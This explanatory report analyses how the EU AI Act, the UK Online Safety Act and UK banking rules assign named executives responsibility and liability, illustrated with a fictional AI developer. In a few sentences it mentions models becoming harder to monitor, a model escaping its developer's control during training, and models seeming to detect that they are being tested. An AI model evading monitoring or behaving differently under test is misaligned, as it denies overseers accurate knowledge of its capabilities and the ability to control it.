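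In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies could describe any new division of responsibility when they answer the question about changed practices, though the newsletter does not say that the Commission asked them to do so.

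The AI Office can also learn about problems from outsiders and insiders. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes three channels that the Commission opened in August:

- Anyone can use a complaint tool to report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has not met its duties on matters such as documentation, copyright and cybersecurity.
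- People who work with a provider can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for checking an allocation of responsibility. An official who reads that a Chief Risk Officer monitors every release cannot tell whether the research department ignores that officer, but someone on the officer's staff can. Providers based outside the EU also have an authorised representative inside it. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a representative that believes the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

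The AI Office has few people to follow up on such reports. Stan counts 36 staff in its evaluation unit. Christoph cites the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it can bring in outside experts for evaluations. But the Digital Omnibus also gave it more work, including supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models.

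Staff shortages may affect Commitment 8 less than other parts of the Code. One lawyer can read a Framework in a day and see whether it assigns risk ownership to anyone, while testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and a lot of computing power. Checking whether an executive has the authority described on paper takes longer. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to build up the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

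The EU's Digital Services Act suggests that a fine could take years. The law began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. It issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Christoph points out that more officials worked on enforcing that law, and that they had years of experience with competition cases.

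### Who can be fined?

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine only providers. The Commission's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so an individual who developed a model and placed it on the EU market under their own name could in theory be fined. But an executive of a company that does this is not the provider. The Commission therefore cannot fine Larkfield's Head of Research, even if the Framework makes that person responsible for the risk and the records show that they ignored it. The article also gives the Commission no power to ban them from the industry.

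Article 91 requires the people authorised to represent the company to answer requests for information, and they may use lawyers. If the answer is misleading, the fine still falls on the company.

An executive could still face consequences under other laws. Larkfield might dismiss its Head of Research, or sue them to recover some of its losses, as Siemens sued its former finance chief over bribery. National law would determine whether Larkfield could recover the fine itself. The board would also have to choose to sue, and it would be less likely to do so if the directors had approved the Framework that left the job unclear.

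## When are named senior managers criminally liable under the UK Online Safety Act?

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, require an online platform to name a senior manager when Ofcom demands information from it. If the platform then withholds the information, lies or destroys evidence, the named manager is also guilty of a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to stop the platform from doing so. This liability covers the supply of information to Ofcom, not the safety of the platform as a whole.

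Prosecutors can also charge managers who have not been named. An officer of a company is guilty of almost any offence the company commits under the Act, including disobeying certain safety orders from Ofcom, if the officer agreed to the offence, knowingly let it happen or caused it by neglect.

### How Ofcom obtains a name

The process starts with an information notice. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, such as a platform's risk assessments. It can also make a platform produce new information or test an algorithm while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. In the notice, Ofcom must describe the information it wants, explain why, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of not complying.

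Section 103 allows Ofcom to include in an information notice a requirement that the company name a senior manager. The company must choose someone it could reasonably expect to be able to ensure it complies with the notice, and must tell that person they have been named. The notice must explain what could happen to the manager if the company fails to comply.

A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company organises its compliance with the Act, or in running that work. A head of trust and safety would usually qualify, but a head of research with no role in compliance would not, even if their work had created the danger. The EU Code's presumption clause would make that head of research the risk owner.

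The company names a senior manager for one particular notice from Ofcom. If Ofcom sends another notice, it has to ask for a name again, and the company may choose somebody else. UK banking rules, by contrast, make a manager responsible for as long as they hold the post.

### Offences over an information notice

Sections 109 and 110 pair each offence by the company with an offence by the named manager. Section 113 sets the penalties.

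| What the company does | Company's offence | Named manager's offence | Maximum penalty for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to comply with the notice | 109(1) | 110(2) | A fine |
| Gives information that it knows is materially false, or is reckless about whether it is | 109(3) | 110(4) | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Encrypts information to stop Ofcom understanding it | 109(4) | 110(5) | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
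| Suppresses, destroys or alters information to keep it from Ofcom | 109(5) | 110(6) | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Deletes or alters information about a child who has died, to keep it from an official investigation | 109(6A) | 110(6A) | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

Parliament added the last pair in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It applies where Ofcom has ordered a company to preserve records of how the child used its service.

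A manager can therefore go to prison only if the company lied, or hid or destroyed information, and not just because it failed to answer.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, adds a public feed where users share images they have made with its model. Ofcom demands the results of Larkfield's tests for child abuse images and requires it to name a senior manager. Larkfield names its Head of Trust and Safety. The chief executive then has the worst results deleted. The Head of Trust and Safety knew about the plan and did nothing to stop it, so they may be guilty even though they deleted nothing. They would have a much better case if they had told staff in writing to keep the files, secured a copy and alerted the company's lawyers.

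If Larkfield gives Ofcom every result it asked for on time, the Head of Trust and Safety commits no offence under section 110, even if the results are very bad.

Section 110 gives the manager several defences. A manager charged over a failure to comply can show that they became a senior manager too recently to have prevented it. For the other offences, they can show that they were not a senior manager when the act took place. For any of the offences, they can show that they did not know the company had named them. Under section 201, the manager only has to produce enough evidence to raise a defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

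Section 110 leaves a gap because it applies only to a person whom the company has named "in a response to that notice". A company that ignores the notice therefore has no named manager. A manager can be liable for the offence of failing to comply only if the company names them but withholds something else.

### A fine or a prosecution

Ofcom cannot go straight from an unanswered notice to a criminal court. Section 199 sets out the steps:

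1. Ofcom gives the company a provisional notice saying that it appears to have broken the rules.
2. It then issues a confirmation decision, a formal finding that also tells the company what to do and by when.
3. The company misses that deadline.
4. Prosecutors can then charge the company and the named manager, provided that Ofcom has not already fined the company for the failure and no court has restricted its service.

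These steps apply only to a failure to comply. Prosecutors can bring a case over false or destroyed information without waiting for a confirmation decision.

If Ofcom fines the company for any offence in the table, the named manager can't be prosecuted for failing to prevent that offence, so Ofcom has to choose between the two. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, after an investigation that it controls. A prosecution needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and if the company merely failed to answer, the manager can only be fined. Ofcom therefore has little reason to prefer a prosecution unless the company has lied or destroyed evidence.

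### Disobeying a safety decision

Section 138 comes closer to punishing unsafe conduct. A company commits a crime if, without reasonable excuse, it fails to take certain steps that Ofcom has ordered in a confirmation decision. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

When Parliament passed the Act, the offence covered child sexual abuse material and a short list of duties to protect children. The list includes the duty on social media and similar services to keep children away from pornography and content that encourages suicide or self-harm, but not the equivalent duty on search services.

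The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a duty covering intimate images shared without consent. Since 29 June 2026, platforms have had to run systems designed to take such an image down within 48 hours of a report. If Ofcom finds that a platform has broken this duty and orders it to take particular steps, disobeying the order is a crime.

In every case, the offence is disobeying Ofcom's decision. A platform that exposed children to harmful content for years but then fully complied with the decision would not have committed this offence, though Ofcom could still fine it.

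Section 138 also does not mention senior managers. It applies to whoever receives the confirmation decision, which is normally the company. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords that "senior executives of the service could be personally criminally liable" over intimate images, but the liability she described depended on another part of the Act.

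### Officers who consent, connive or neglect their duty

Under section 202, if a company commits an offence under the Act with an officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty. This applies to every offence in the Act except those in Part 10, which deals with harmful messages that individuals send.

Consent means that the officer knew what the company was doing and agreed to it. Connivance usually means that the officer knew and did nothing to stop it. Neglect does not require knowledge, but the officer must have failed in a duty of their own. A record of who was responsible for what could therefore help a prosecutor, just as a Framework could help a shareholder in Delaware.

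The section covers directors, managers, company secretaries and similar officers. English courts have read "manager" narrowly in similar laws. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Francis Boal, an assistant general manager at the London bookshop Foyles, for breaches of fire safety law. It held that such provisions were meant for people with real authority over company policy, rather than anyone who runs a shop from day to day.

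Suppose Ofcom orders Larkfield to put age checks on its feed by 1 March. The chief executive tells the engineers to finish a new product first, and Larkfield misses the deadline. Larkfield has probably committed an offence under section 138, and the chief executive, whom it never had to name to anyone, consented to it.

A fine on the company may also protect officers less when the offence is a breach of section 138. Section 199 expressly protects a named manager once Ofcom has fined the company. For a breach of section 138, the Act only bars prosecutors from charging "the person" whom Ofcom has fined, which would be the company. Its officers may therefore still face charges, although a court might think it unfair to try them for an offence when it can no longer try the company.

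Under section 106, Ofcom can also summon any current or former officer or employee to an interview during an investigation. Anyone who stays away without a reasonable excuse, or who knowingly or recklessly gives false answers, commits an offence punishable by a fine.

Since June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has also made an organisation guilty of any criminal offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the person was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", a test that had made large companies hard to convict.

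### How Parliament widened the liability

The government first preferred to limit managers' criminal liability to offences involving information. When it consulted on online regulation in 2019, it asked whether managers should face criminal sanctions but saw difficulties, including specifying which roles the law would cover, according to a briefing by Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights organisation. Its 2021 draft bill contained information offences for managers, but they would not have taken effect for about two years. In 2022 ministers shortened the delay to two months.

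In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs, led by Miriam Cates and Sir Bill Cash, backed an amendment that would have gone much further, making senior managers criminally liable if their platforms broke the duties to protect children. Labour supported it, so the government faced defeat.

The rebels argued that the largest companies could treat fines as a cost of doing business, while executives would take the threat of prison seriously. They noted that managers in construction and finance already faced personal liability. The children's charity NSPCC also campaigned for the change. Supporters thought it made little sense to threaten managers with prison for misleading Ofcom about a danger to children but not for ignoring the danger.

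Opponents feared that managers who were unsure about a post would have it removed, even if it was lawful, because they could not be imprisoned for removing too much. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned that the penalties would affect public-interest websites as well as large companies. There was also a problem of legal certainty. People should be able to know in advance what the criminal law requires of them, but the duties require "proportionate" systems, and two competent managers can disagree about what is proportionate.

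Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, reached a deal with the rebels before the vote. She promised an amendment aimed at managers who consent to or connive at ignoring the child safety rules. It would be modelled partly on an Irish law that punishes people for defying a regulator's notice. The government added the offence in the House of Lords later that year, and it became section 138.

The compromise addressed the uncertainty, because a confirmation decision tells a company exactly what it has to do. Managers can also avoid prosecution by obeying the decision. The rebels had wanted managers to worry about prosecution before any child was harmed, but the new offence gives them little reason to until Ofcom has investigated and ruled.

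In practice, individuals' criminal liability under the Act still mostly concerns information. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal liability of senior managers and other individuals* (2023) found that most of the personal offences in the bill in April 2023 were about information. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* similarly says that the final law does not introduce "wholesale criminal liability for directors".

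In February 2026 the government said that platforms would risk fines of up to 10% of global revenue if they failed to remove intimate images within 48 hours. In April it added the threat of prison, as The Star's *UK threatens tech bosses with jail* (2026) reported. The change met much less resistance than in 2023. The Conservative front bench in the Lords welcomed it, and the bill became law on 29 April.

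### Enforcement and managers abroad

The first fines Ofcom issued under the Act were against companies. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring two information requests, plus £100 for each further day it didn't respond, up to a limit. In November Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site, £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran pornography sites, £1 million over age checks and £50,000 over information requests.

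All three companies had failed to answer an information notice, the failure that section 110(2) covers. Ofcom announced no action against a manager in any of these cases. Once it had fined the companies, it could not have prosecuted a named manager for the same failures.

The public cannot easily tell how often Ofcom asks for a name, because companies supply it in their replies to Ofcom. The power may therefore have effects that the public does not see. For example, an executive who learns that the company is about to name them has a strong reason to read the reply before it is sent.

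Many of the most important executives are outside the UK. Henrietta Ronson, a partner at the law firm Corker Binning, told New Law Journal (*Making tech execs criminally liable*, 2026) that the liability for intimate images was likely to produce faster compliance, but raised the problem of territorial jurisdiction. The Act applies to companies incorporated abroad, but getting their managers into a British court is difficult.

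Extradition from the United States would be hard. The treaty between the two countries covers only conduct that both can punish with at least a year in prison. A named manager whose company fails to answer Ofcom faces only a fine, so the treaty does not apply. Lying to Ofcom or disobeying a decision on children's safety carries up to two years in prison in the UK, but the conduct would also have to carry at least a year under American law. That is doubtful for orders to remove or restrict content, because the US constitution protects much of what Ofcom regulates. In August 2025, the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech.

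The threat of prosecution matters more to a company with staff in London, or to an executive who wants to travel there. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in the city.

A separate rule on weapons is meant to solve this problem by requiring someone UK authorities can hold responsible. Under section 21 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, police can order a platform to remove illegal content about knives and other weapons within 48 hours. They can send the order to both the company and its "content manager". A UK Parliament document on the bill describes this person as a designated executive based in the UK, who would face a civil penalty of up to £10,000 if the content stayed up. The company would face up to £60,000.

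This rule combines a duty to designate a responsible person with personal liability, and both apply to removing dangerous content rather than supplying information. The liability is modest, since £10,000 is a small sum for an executive at a large platform and no crime is involved. The scheme still needed further regulations after the Act passed, according to the law firm DWF's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

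### Which AI services does the Act cover?

The Online Safety Act regulates services by what they let people do, so some AI products fall within it and others do not. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
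- it does not generate pornographic content.

Whether the Act covers an AI chatbot can depend on the product's design. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom could investigate the platform because Grok was built into X, where users share content with one another. It might not have been able to investigate a standalone chatbot that produced the same images. In a letter about their own bill, the ministers Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt admitted that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026).

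Many leading chatbots can search the web, and some let users share conversations. Their developers may therefore already provide a regulated service, at least for those features. If so, Ofcom could send them an information notice about the risk of illegal content and require them to name a senior manager.

Ofcom can demand information from anyone who appears to have it, including a developer that only supplies a model to other companies. But its power to require a company to name a senior manager applies only to providers of regulated services, as do the offences in section 109. If Larkfield licensed its model to a social network, Ofcom could demand test results from Larkfield but could not make it name anybody.

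In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes a House of Lords vote on 18 March to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In April MPs rejected the Lords' proposal but backed making executives liable over intimate images, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026).

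Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations extending the Online Safety Act's duties to any internet service that can generate content with AI. They can also give Ofcom the same powers over these services that it has over platforms, including the power to issue information notices. Ofcom could then make the provider of any chatbot covered by the regulations name a senior manager, whether or not the chatbot searches the web. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it has put forward draft regulations by then.

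Ministers can use this power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", a list of crimes that includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. They also cannot change the Act's definition of harm, which covers physical and psychological harm to individuals. The power could cover a model that helps a terrorist, but probably not one that escapes its developer's control during training, because that model might never be part of an internet service.

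The 2026 Act creates one set of crimes for people who build AI tools. It is now an offence to make or supply a tool designed to produce fake intimate images. A similar offence for tools that generate child abuse images carries up to five years in prison, but it had no start date when the first offence took effect in June. If a company commits the child abuse offence, its officers are also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it, but not if they were only negligent. The tool must have been "made or adapted" for that purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else misuses should not normally be liable.

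### The UK's position on frontier developers

The UK has no law specifically for developers of the most capable AI models. Labour promised binding rules for them in its 2024 election manifesto but has not passed any. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, and developers give it access voluntarily.

*Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report, addresses the subject. The government holds that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. Until there is such a bill, UK law doesn't require a developer in London to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. A developer that has signed the EU Code may still have to do so.

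Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in March 2025. It would have required ministers to make regulations obliging every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. The officer would have had to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias.

The bill was so broad that a bakery using a chatbot to answer customers would have needed an AI officer, as would a company training a frontier model. It did not separate the people who create a risk from those who check it, and it set no specific penalty for the officer. It was a private member's bill without government support, and such bills lapse when a parliamentary session ends. A new session opened on 13 May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026).

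If ministers write a law for frontier developers, they could easily copy section 103. A regulator could demand a company's test results and make it name an executive responsible for their accuracy. That would address a weakness, since regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. But an executive who truthfully reported a dangerous result and released the model anyway would not be liable under such a provision. To cover that decision, Parliament would have to attach liability to the release itself, or at least let the regulator order a delay and make disobeying that order a crime.

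## How do named-person rules work in banking and other regulated industries?

A UK bank needs a regulator's approval to appoint its top executives, and it must file a document for each one setting out their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who ran that part of the business and can fine or ban them if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Regulators have rarely imposed these penalties. Three EU laws also give duties to boards or compliance heads, but none combines individual approval, written responsibilities and personal sanctions as the UK rules do.

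### How the UK regime allocates responsibility

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the 2013 banking commission. It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

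"Senior management functions" include the jobs of chief executive, chief risk officer, head of internal audit and chair of the board. Before someone takes one of these jobs permanently, the regulator considers whether they are honest, competent and financially sound. If a post falls vacant unexpectedly, a stand-in can start at once. Since April 2026, the firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides, according to the law firm HFW (2026). The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to stand-ins.

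The regulators also publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as the firm's policy against financial crime and protecting the independence of internal audit. A firm must give each of these to a senior manager. Every other part of a bank's business must also have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it.

Banks record this in two kinds of document. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the bank sends to the regulator with the application and updates when the job changes. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing its committees, its reporting lines and who is responsible for what. An official can compare the two to spot a task that appears in nobody's statement, or one that two managers each think belongs to the other.

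To sanction a manager for the firm's breach, the regulator has to prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect. Managers can delegate tasks, but they must choose suitable people and keep checking on them. The regulators can fine managers without limit, censure them publicly, restrict their roles and ban them from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

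Staff below this level who could still do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers, do not need the regulator's approval. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

### From a failed computer migration to one executive

In April 2018 TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer system over a weekend. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

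The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains how the regulator traced responsibility for that weekend to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. The PRA started with the rule that TSB had broken, which requires UK banks to supervise their suppliers properly, even those in their own group. TSB had hired SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, to build and run the new system, and the PRA found that the bank had relied on SABIS too heavily.

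The PRA then had to establish who was responsible. Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but TSB had made him responsible for its relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable.

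Finally, the PRA examined what Abarca had done. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the system was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on assurances from SABIS's suppliers. Those assurances came with caveats, and some only described what the suppliers expected to happen. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned the assurances. He told TSB's board in a single paragraph that he was satisfied with SABIS's confirmation, and the board's papers did not include the letter. Smaller launches in the preceding months had gone badly, but he had not made sure TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

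He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had always meant to wait until the system was ready. The direct causes of the failure were mostly problems of configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA did not find that he caused it. But it found that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job and had contributed to the disruption.

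In April 2023, almost five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. TSB had already paid the two regulators £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, and had paid customers £32.7 million.

An executive at an AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an outside laboratory writes that it expects a new model to pass its biological tests, and the Head of Research tells the board that the laboratory is satisfied before the last results have come in. The board would then be relying on a prediction as if it were a test result.

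### The regime's record

Abarca's case is unusual because the PRA fined him for failing to control part of the business. The best-known case under the regime concerned an executive's own behaviour. Regulators hardly need a map of responsibilities in such cases, because they already know who acted. In May 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban Staley and fine him £1.8 million over a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

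Few senior managers have been sanctioned under the regime. Around its fifth anniversary, the FCA had opened about 34 investigations into senior managers and fined one, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. The low number could mean that managers were behaving well or that cases were too hard to prove.

Official evaluations have relied largely on what firms report. In the PRA's evaluation of December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour, though firms may hesitate to tell their supervisor otherwise. An FCA review of banks in 2019 found that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes the regime as "widely hailed as a success" and notes that other countries have copied it, but popularity with lawyers and regulators is weak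 evidence that it prevents harm. Its effect is hard to test because all UK banks came under the rules on the same day, leaving no similar UK banks to compare them with.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators consulted on reducing the regime's burden on firms, which they aim to halve. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded from a decade's experience that several statutory requirements brought no further improvement in governance or conduct. Firms complained most about certification, which required thousands of individual assessments a year in large companies.

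In April 2026, the regulators made the changes that their existing powers allowed. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) includes measures to reduce the burden of statements of responsibilities, responsibilities maps and prescribed responsibilities. According to the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), firms widely wanted the regime simplified without losing its benefits.

Larger changes need an act of Parliament. The Treasury plans to remove certification and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute, so that regulators can write their own rules. It would also let regulators choose some senior roles for which a firm need only assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator of the appointment. People appointed this way would still be senior managers, with the same duties and exposure to sanctions.

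On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed how they would use these powers. The proposals would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and, by the FCA's estimate, save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Far fewer roles would face enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). The bill behind the changes reached the House of Commons in September and had not become law by late November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026).

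Critics worry most about the loss of prior approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that company-led notification could let unsuitable people in. A minority of respondents to the Treasury's consultation feared that a firm might appoint the wrong person under pressure from its group's headquarters. That objection would apply fairly strongly to the European subsidiaries of American AI developers.

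Ministers and regulators are reducing the checks on who gets a job but keeping the rule that an identifiable person must answer for the work. This suggests they value assigning responsibility more than vetting.

### Who answers for AI in a bank?

UK financial regulators have not created a senior manager role for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and PRA told a parliamentary committee that banks did not need one. The law firm expects responsibility for AI to fall in many firms to the head of operations, who usually runs technology. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

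Named-person rules are simple to apply while people make the decisions. *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026, describes five levels of autonomy, from a person using AI as a tool to AI acting within set limits while a person only monitors it. It found that the regime works well for the first three levels, where a person still decides. Oversight becomes harder at the fourth, where AI prepares a decision and a person authorises it. At the fifth, a manager might struggle to show that they had any meaningful control.

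For example, an AI agent might approve thousands of small loans a day while its model gradually changes. The manager in charge of lending is still accountable, but it is unclear how many decisions they must check or how soon they should notice the change. Firms asked for guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. No respondents to the review wanted to change the accountability model itself, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

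In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability it expects, as the law firm Ropes & Gray reported. In October the FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

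Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person approve each important decision (reported in Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A clerk who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour may add little, whereas a senior manager can decide whether the bank should use the system at all.

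The regime does not cover executives at an AI developer unless the developer is itself a regulated financial firm. If a bank's lending agent fails because of a flaw in a model the bank bought, the FCA can ask whether the bank's executive checked the supplier properly, as the PRA did with Abarca, but it cannot use the regime against the executive who released the model. The Treasury can bring a supplier's services under the regulators' direct oversight by designating the supplier a "critical third party", but this does not make the supplier's executives senior managers under the regime.

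### Three EU laws on management duties

| Law | What must someone approve or oversee? | Who? | Can authorities sanction individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, Article 20 | Measures to manage cybersecurity risk | The management body | Yes, as national law provides |
| DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance, Article 5 | The framework for managing technology risk, including strategy, recovery plans, audit plans and budget | The management body | Yes, under conditions set by national law |
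| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Policies on systemic risks from very large platforms and search engines, and compliance with the Act | The management body approves the policies; an independent head of compliance monitors compliance | No; fines fall on the platform |

The NIS2 directive covers essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and data centres, so it can apply to an AI developer that runs its own infrastructure. Directors must approve and oversee their organisation's cybersecurity measures and take training in cybersecurity. Article 20 requires EU countries to ensure that management bodies "can be held liable" for breaches, but leaves most of the detail to them. Germany's law, in force since December 2025, makes managers who neglect these duties liable to their own company for the damage. Under a separate article, if other enforcement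 against an essential organisation fails, authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive or legal representative from performing managerial functions.

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, has the structure closest to Commitment 8 of the EU Code. A firm's management body bears final responsibility for managing technology risk and must set clear roles for everyone who works on it. The firm must also create a role to monitor its technology suppliers, or make a member of senior management responsible for this. Larger firms must separate risk management, control and internal audit, and DORA mentions the three lines model as a way to do so. DORA goes further than the Code on enforcement, because national authorities must be able to penalise directors and other individuals who, under national law, are responsible for a breach.

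Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give the Commission the name and contact details of their head of compliance. This person must be a senior manager who is independent of the company's operations and reports directly to the management body. The company cannot remove them without that body's approval. The compliance staff check that the company identifies its systemic risks and takes measures against them, and they organise the yearly outside audit. "Systemic risks" here means the dangers of a platform, such as the spread of illegal content, not those of an AI model.

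The head of compliance is protected against dismissal and faces no personal fine, which makes it easier to bring the board bad news. The Code does not require companies to create a protected post or to name anyone to the AI Office. The EU could add both requirements to its AI rules without creating any personal liability, and it has already imposed them on several of the same companies.

### What would carry over to AI developers?

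The documents would transfer most easily to AI developers. A developer that has followed Commitment 8 has already decided who does what, so its lawyers would need a few weeks at most to write a statement for each executive and a map of the whole company. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, had prepared these documents early on, its Heads of Research and Product would have seen that neither of their statements included withdrawing a dangerous model.

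The lack of licensing is a bigger obstacle. A bank needs permission to operate, and its regulator can refuse to approve an executive or withdraw that permission. AI developers need no such licence in the EU or the UK. A regulator could still require them to tell it who their senior managers are, as the UK now plans for some roles in finance, and a law could create fines and bans directly. The regulator could not block an unsuitable appointment in advance, but it could still trace a failure to a person.

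The reasonable-steps standard would be harder to copy. The PRA could judge Abarca against detailed outsourcing rules and years of practice at other banks. AI developers have no comparable rules on how long to test a model for dangerous abilities, or how much to trust a result when the model seems to detect that it is being tested. An executive could follow one year's best practice and look careless the next. The standard would be clearest where an executive ignored the company's own written procedure or gave the board an assurance without evidence, so regulators should probably start with such cases.

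The UK regime covers tens of thousands of firms, while the Code's drafters expected at most about 15 providers. With so few providers, a regulator could more easily know the people it supervises. If each provider had ten senior managers, there would be at most about 150. However, there would also be few cases, so the meaning of "reasonable steps" would develop slowly. Banning one of the few people who understand a company's most dangerous models could also make the company less safe for a time.

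Staffing would limit enforcement more than the approval of executives. The FCA (2026) decided 99.7% of applications for senior manager roles within the three-month legal deadline, but it has roughly 5,000 employees, while the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36. Investigating an executive requires reconstructing what that person knew on particular dates. UK regulators took years to investigate Abarca, even though his case ended in a settlement.

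### Proposals and objections

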